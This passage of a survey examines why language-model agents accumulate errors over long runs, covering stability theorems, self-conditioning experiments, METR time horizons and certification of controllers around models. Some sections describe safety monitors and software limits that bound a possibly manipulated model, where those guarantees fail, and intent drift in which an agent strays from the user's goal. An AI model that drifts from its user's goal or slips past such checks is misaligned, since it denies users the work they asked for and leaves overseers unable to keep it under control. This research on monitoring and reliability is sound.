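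Some experimental models come closer to the theory's assumptions by feeding an internal vector back at each reasoning step instead of choosing a token. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) compared two such methods, CODI and COCONUT, on small models over six steps. The steps became shorter in CODI, which suggests convergence, but step length jumped partway through in COCONUT. The paper's "Lyapunov sensitivity" is the logarithm of the ratio of one step's length to the previous step's. It would be negative for two runs that each slow down and stop at different answers, so it does not show that runs converge to each other.

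### Theorems that assume their own decay or growth

Two 2026 papers derive a maximum length for reliable reasoning. Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, considers how well the model's state distinguishes a correct line of reasoning from an incorrect one. Call this $D_t$, with 1 meaning perfectly and 0 meaning not at all. If each step multiplies it by at most $\eta < 1$, then

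$$D_L \le \eta^L D_0,$$

and any advantage for the correct conclusion disappears exponentially with the length $L$.

The deduction is simple, but Liao says that the assumption $\eta < 1$ is "not derived here", and the result depends almost entirely on the value of $\eta$. With $D_0 = 1$, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 2,300 steps for $\eta = 0.999$ and after about 230,000 for $\eta = 0.99999$. If the context is never cut, correct and incorrect reasoning both remain in it word for word and can always be told apart, so $\eta = 1$ and the theorem predicts no decay. A model may still fail to use what is in its context, and only measurements can show how often.

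Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, instead assume that errors grow. With a positive exponent $\chi$, random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ at each step and a tolerance $\Psi$ for the accumulated error, they get a maximum length of

$$N^* \approx \frac{1}{2\chi}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\Psi(e^{2\chi}-1)}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

For $\Psi = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, this is about 70 steps at $\chi = 0.05$ and 460 at $\chi = 0.005$. The derivation includes no proof for its claim that error growth is typical of complex tasks. It also calculates growth from the eigenvalues of matrices that change at every step, which can give the wrong answer even for two-by-two matrices. Its state vector leaves out the context, although the next step depends on the context.

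The two assumptions can hold at the same time, because in a noisy chaotic system individual runs separate while the overall distribution stops depending on where it started. Falling accuracy on long problems therefore does not confirm either theorem.

Li, Wu and colleagues use their analysis to design a method that keeps only a summary of the reasoning when a measure of uncertainty gets too high. It succeeded on 76.4% of a long-text benchmark, three times the rate of one earlier adaptive method. This result supports restarting from summaries but does not support the formula. The method treats a summary as nearly free of error, although the same model writes it from the flawed reasoning.

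Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, propose that drift in conversations settles at an equilibrium. They measured drift as the difference between a model's next-token probabilities and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. In one task, models had to keep to a format while the user made conflicting requests over eight turns, and drift fluctuated around a fairly steady level. In more realistic customer-service conversations, reminders of the goal usually reduced drift. For one model, the estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6.

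They explain this with a recursion that assumes a factor below 1, and call the resulting bound interpretive. The bound cannot hold as written, because it limits an absolute value but would eventually become negative if reminders were stronger than the noise. They also take a negative slope between the current drift and its next change as evidence of a restoring force, but with so few turns, even a random walk with no restoring force usually gives a negative slope. An equilibrium can also be poor. In the format task, two of the models settled at about 15 and 17.5, while GPT-4.1 stayed near 0.7.

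| Work | What it examined | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Farid | Escape from repetition loops, up to 320 tokens | Proof of the formula, plus measurement |
| Shimao and Khern-am-nuai | Small internal changes at single tokens | Measurement |
| *Chaos in reason* | Separation of nearby reasoning runs | Measurement |
| Shimao and colleagues | Committees over 20 rounds | Measurement |
| Tacheny | Two prompts, 50 rewrites each | Measurement, with "contractive" as an analogy |
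| Duraipandian and colleagues | Six internal reasoning steps | Measurement, with the exponent as an analogy |
| Dongre and colleagues | Short conversations | Measurement, with the bound as an analogy |
| Liao | Decay of correct reasoning | Proof from an assumed decay; analogy for real models |
| Li and colleagues | Maximum reasoning length | Approximate derivation from assumed growth; analogy for real models |

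### Certifying a smaller part

Stability theory works best when the proof does not depend on how the language model behaves. Suppose a model sets the target temperature $\theta_t$ of a room, and at each step the room's temperature $h_t$ moves a tenth of the way toward that target: $h_{t+1} = 0.9h_t + 0.1\theta_t$. Ordinary software limits the target to between 15 and 25 degrees. If the room's temperature starts in that range, it stays there for a run of any length, whatever the model writes and even if someone has manipulated the model.

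The same argument works for some software tools. A payment tool that refuses any transfer larger than the balance keeps the balance at or above zero after any number of calls, as long as the agent has no other way to reach the account.

Du and Chan recommend this structure for physical systems. The language model acts as a slow supervisor that adjusts goals or settings every few seconds or minutes, while a fast controller with its own certificate keeps the machine stable. Their examples show that guarantees weaken as the model gets closer to direct control:

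| Example | What the language model does | What checks it | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | Writes code for industrial controllers | Formal verification before use | Proof for the verified code |
| SwarmGPT | Proposes flight paths for drones | An optimizer that corrects the paths | Comes from the optimizer |
| Safety chip | Chooses an agent's actions | A monitor that vetoes rule violations | Covers only the written rules |
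| SayCan | Plans a robot's tasks | A learned estimate of which skills are feasible | Screening during the run |
| RT-2 | Controls a robot directly | Nothing built in | Essentially none |

A summary of the agent's state could also be certified if software controlled how the summary changes. For example, a committee's recorded preferences could move only a tenth of the way toward each new vote. This would limit the effect of any single message, but it would also slow the record's response to a good argument.

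Du and Chan also outline how to bound the effect of the model's mistakes. If its settings are wrong by at most $\delta$, the controller's commands change by at most a constant times $\delta$, and input-to-state stability limits the resulting deviation. They call this "a design template, not a theorem", and later say that nobody can reliably bound $\delta$, because language models remain confident when they are wrong.

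Limiting the allowed settings requires no knowledge of the model, but it gives only a loose bound. In the heating example, both the target and the room temperature can be wrong by up to 10 degrees. A tighter bound has to be statistical. *Conformal prediction*, for instance, uses past examples to decide when a planner is too uncertain and should ask for help. But if a constant risk remains at each decision, it adds up over a long run.

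Switching between settings can also be unsafe, even if each setting is certified. A language model that switches between two certified controllers could make differences grow, just as alternating between the stable matrix $W$ and its transpose did. A single Lyapunov function that works for every permitted setting would rule this out, but Du and Chan found that researchers have mostly not analyzed such switching.

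The most serious limitation is that the certificate covers the machine but not the task. A robot arm can stay within its safe region for 10,000 steps and still pack the wrong order every time. In programming or research, there may be no separate machine to certify, because the product is the text the agent writes.

Some text can be checked directly, though. In Anthropic's 11-day effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, a computer checked the proof, so its validity did not depend on how far the agents had drifted. Such a check does not guarantee that the agents will finish. Du and Chan report that a language model that must keep revising a plan until it passes an outside check often runs out of allotted attempts first.

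## Measured error and drift in long agent runs

Since no stability theorem bounds the errors of a language-model agent, researchers measure them. The simplest model treats a run as a series of independent steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$ and any error ruins the task, it completes a $t$-step task with probability $p^t$. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

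This model assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a run, whatever happened earlier, and that the agent never corrects an error. Under these assumptions, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate the *horizon length*, the number of steps at which the success rate falls to $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For a success rate of 50%, the horizon is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a short test, but it makes the horizon ten times as long. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had drawn a pessimistic conclusion from similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed."

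### Adding numbers for 100 turns

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns common five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. It must give the new total without writing out any steps.

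A turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so turn accuracy measures only the per-step error $\varepsilon$.

Of seven open models with 4 to 32 billion weights, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without any error fell below 50% within 15 turns. If accuracy were constant, the share would fall that fast only if the model got at most 95.5% of turns right. Turn accuracy started higher and declined during the run. Larger models lasted longer, although the task needs no more knowledge at turn 50 than at turn 1.

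### Planting errors in the history

Accuracy might decline because the context gets longer or because it accumulates the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a controlled share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so a longer context did some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors in the history, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have over 200 billion weights, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy.

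One possible explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The same tendency is useful when the prompt contains correct examples.

Self-conditioning breaks the independence assumption, but the error rate does not have to grow without limit. Suppose the error rate at the next turn is $a + bf$, where $f$ is the share of earlier turns with an error. If $b$ is below 1, the average error rate settles at $a/(1-b)$. For $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.8$, this is 5%, but the rate approaches it very slowly:

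| Turn | Average error rate, b = 0.8 | Average error rate, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 11 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 101 | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| 1,001 | 4.1% | 8.5% |

With $b = 1$, the error rate keeps rising until almost every turn is wrong. A 100-turn test would show a rising error rate in both cases. Planting errors is more informative than watching an ordinary run, because the experimenter sets $f$ and can measure how strongly the next error depends on $f$.

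### Models that reason before they answer

The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, which corresponds to $b$ close to zero.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards these models for correct answers, which may weaken their tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, so the training seems to matter. The second is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. The written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

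Writing out the reasoning also let models do much more in a single turn. The researchers searched for the longest list of words that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The last column of the table shows the per-step error rate that would produce this result if errors were independent.

| Model (2025) | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
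| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six numbers. A transformer could in theory learn to add a whole list in parallel, so Sinha and colleagues also tested multiplying a chain of 2×2 matrices, which is harder to do in parallel. Models that answered directly failed with only two matrices, and written reasoning again helped substantially.

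Much stronger models have since replaced all of these. Sinha and colleagues describe their results as observations about the models of the time, not permanent properties of transformers. Keeping a running total is also much simpler than real agent work, where a plan can change and several answers may be acceptable.

To look for self-conditioning in more realistic work, they read records of failed agent runs and judged that the failure resembled it in about 20% of cases on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online store) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text form). They did not compare these runs with runs given a corrected history, so some agents may have repeated mistakes because they lacked the skill to do anything else.

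### How success falls with task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests agents on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled human, then fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to that time. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

| Model | Added by METR | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
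| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

The figures for the two Opus models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The latest figure comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

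METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures a task's difficulty, and that agents usually finish several times faster than humans, so the horizon is not the length of an agent's run. METR would also count 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because none of the problems depends on the others.

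The measurements have become less certain as models have improved. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. Few tasks were still hard enough to separate the best models. The November update added longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimates.

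Changes in method can also affect the measured horizons. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The growth trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

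The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

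Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. The success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon $T_{50}$ is its half-life:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

This is the independent-step model with time in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth.

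The early data fit a constant risk of failure fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon, which was within the margin of error of the prediction. Ord's curve fit about as well overall as METR's, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant risk would predict. Humans succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which would imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate there was still above 20%.

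In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}.$$

The risk is constant if $k = 1$ and declines over time if $k$ is smaller. For every model, $k$ was significantly below 1. It was typically about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, and it hardly changed as models improved. The table shows what these values mean for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

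| | Constant risk (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | Human value (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success on 40-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Success on 100-hour tasks | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | Under 1 second |

A declining risk of failure improves the odds on very long tasks but makes high reliability harder to reach. The bottom right entry is absurd as a description of people, and it shows how inaccurate a curve fitted around 50% success can be when extrapolated to 99%. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but Ord notes that its 99% horizon is 20 times as long as the Weibull curve's. We can't tell from the data which curve is closer to the truth.

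A declining risk across tasks also does not show that agents become safer as a run continues. METR's curve compares short tasks with long ones and does not follow any single run. Ord had pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easier and harder tasks can produce the same shape. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 45% on 4-hour tasks and 36% on 8-hour tasks, whereas under a single constant risk it would fall from 45% to 20%. The average risk declines only because nearly all the longer tasks that the agent completes are of the easier kind.

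METR found that on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate depends mostly on which tasks it can do, and only partly on the chance that something goes wrong during a run.

### How checking and repair change the curve

If an agent makes an error at 1% of steps and a check immediately catches and fixes 90% of them, the remaining error rate is 0.1%. The agent then completes 100 steps without a lasting error 90% of the time, and 1,000 steps 37% of the time. The success rate still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but it takes about ten times as many steps to fall as far as it would without the check.

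If an agent repairs its earlier errors, its accuracy can level off over a long run. Suppose the work is either correct or wrong, and each step makes correct work wrong with probability 0.01 and repairs wrong work with probability 0.1. The share of runs with correct work then settles at $0.1/(0.1+0.01)$, or 91%, and is the same at step 10,000 as at step 100. The gap to this level shrinks by 11% per step, as in a contracting system with $\lambda = 0.89$.

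This only works for errors that the agent can undo. If one error in 100 is permanent, such as deleting a file with no backup, only about 40% of runs get through 10,000 steps without a permanent error. Faster repair wouldn't help the other 60%.

A check can also damage correct work. If the check that catches 90% of errors also spoils 0.5% of steps, the success rate over 100 steps drops from 90% to 55%. Sinha and colleagues saw a similar problem when they told models to recheck their running total at every turn. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checks filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, partly because they made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

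Deleting old turns worked better. A Gemma 3 model stayed accurate for longer when its context held only the most recent turns, and shorter windows helped more. This method suits the running-total task because the latest total contains everything the model needs, but other tasks may depend on older instructions.

Sinha and colleagues also sampled several answers per turn and took the most common one, which helped only slightly. If three answers each had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. The small benefit suggests that the samples often shared the same mistake.

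### Drift of goals and intent

An agent can carry out every step correctly and still drift from what its user wanted. For example, an agent asked to make a report easier to read might shorten it at each revision until it has removed the findings. Each edit succeeds, so a count of failed steps would miss this kind of drift, which is measured against the user's goal.

*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* calls this *intent drift* and introduces a score for detecting it in long conversations. The score combines the meaning, structure and timing of the messages. It correlated with human ratings at above 0.82 and detected drift earlier than standard measures of text overlap.

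The score's formal guarantees apply to the score itself and do not limit how far a model drifts. One guarantee is that the score only moves in one direction as the conversation gets longer. This suits an alarm, because a later good message cannot hide an earlier departure. But the score also cannot show a conversation returning to its goal, so it is a poor test of whether drift corrects itself.

Larger models may drift more in this way even when they make fewer task errors. Sinha and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger models' personalities changed more over a conversation, whereas larger models kept the running total correct for longer. Progress on task length therefore doesn't show that an agent will keep its character or goal over a longer run.

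### Comparing the curves with the error recursion

The error recursion allows drift to level off, grow linearly or grow exponentially. In measurements on language models, drift has levelled off in some cases and grown in others.

| Measurement | Length | Result | Closest regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total, direct answers | 100 turns | Error rate per turn rises | Faster than linear |
| Running total, Qwen3 reasoning models | 100 turns | Planted errors have no clear effect | No sign of amplification |
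| Keeping to a format (Dongre and colleagues) | 8 turns | Drift fluctuates around a steady level | Levelling off |
| Rewriting for fluency (Tacheny) | 50 rewrites | Similarity to the original settles | Levelling off |
| Committee decisions (Shimao and colleagues) | 20 rounds | Similar runs separate | Roughly exponential, up to a ceiling |

These studies measured different things, so the table does not rank the systems by stability. An error rate can level off while the number of errors keeps growing. At a steady 5% per turn, a run has about 50 errors after 1,000 turns and about 500 after 10,000. If the task keeps a running total, each error stays in that total until something corrects it.

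A fitted curve helps predict runs of similar length on similar tasks, but it misses anything that first happens in longer runs, such as a context that overflows at step 5,000 and forces the agent to work from a summary.

Measuring the rate of a rare failure takes many runs. If an agent completes 300 independent runs without a particular failure, its true failure rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce at least one failure 95% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 runs. METR's evaluations use about 1,000 runs per model, six on each task, and repeated runs of one task provide little evidence about other tasks. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

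New environments can change the curve. METR's standard tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, but its November update added some that require judgment. In one, models had to design evaluations for METR's own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level they called "borderline above the bar".

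Data from inside AI companies show a similar gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving *inference* (running trained models). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of tasks that agents can complete with 80% success. Faisal reports the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google.

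Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam derived them from a separate capability index, so part of the gap may come from that conversion. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, which would lower the success rate without any error by the agent.
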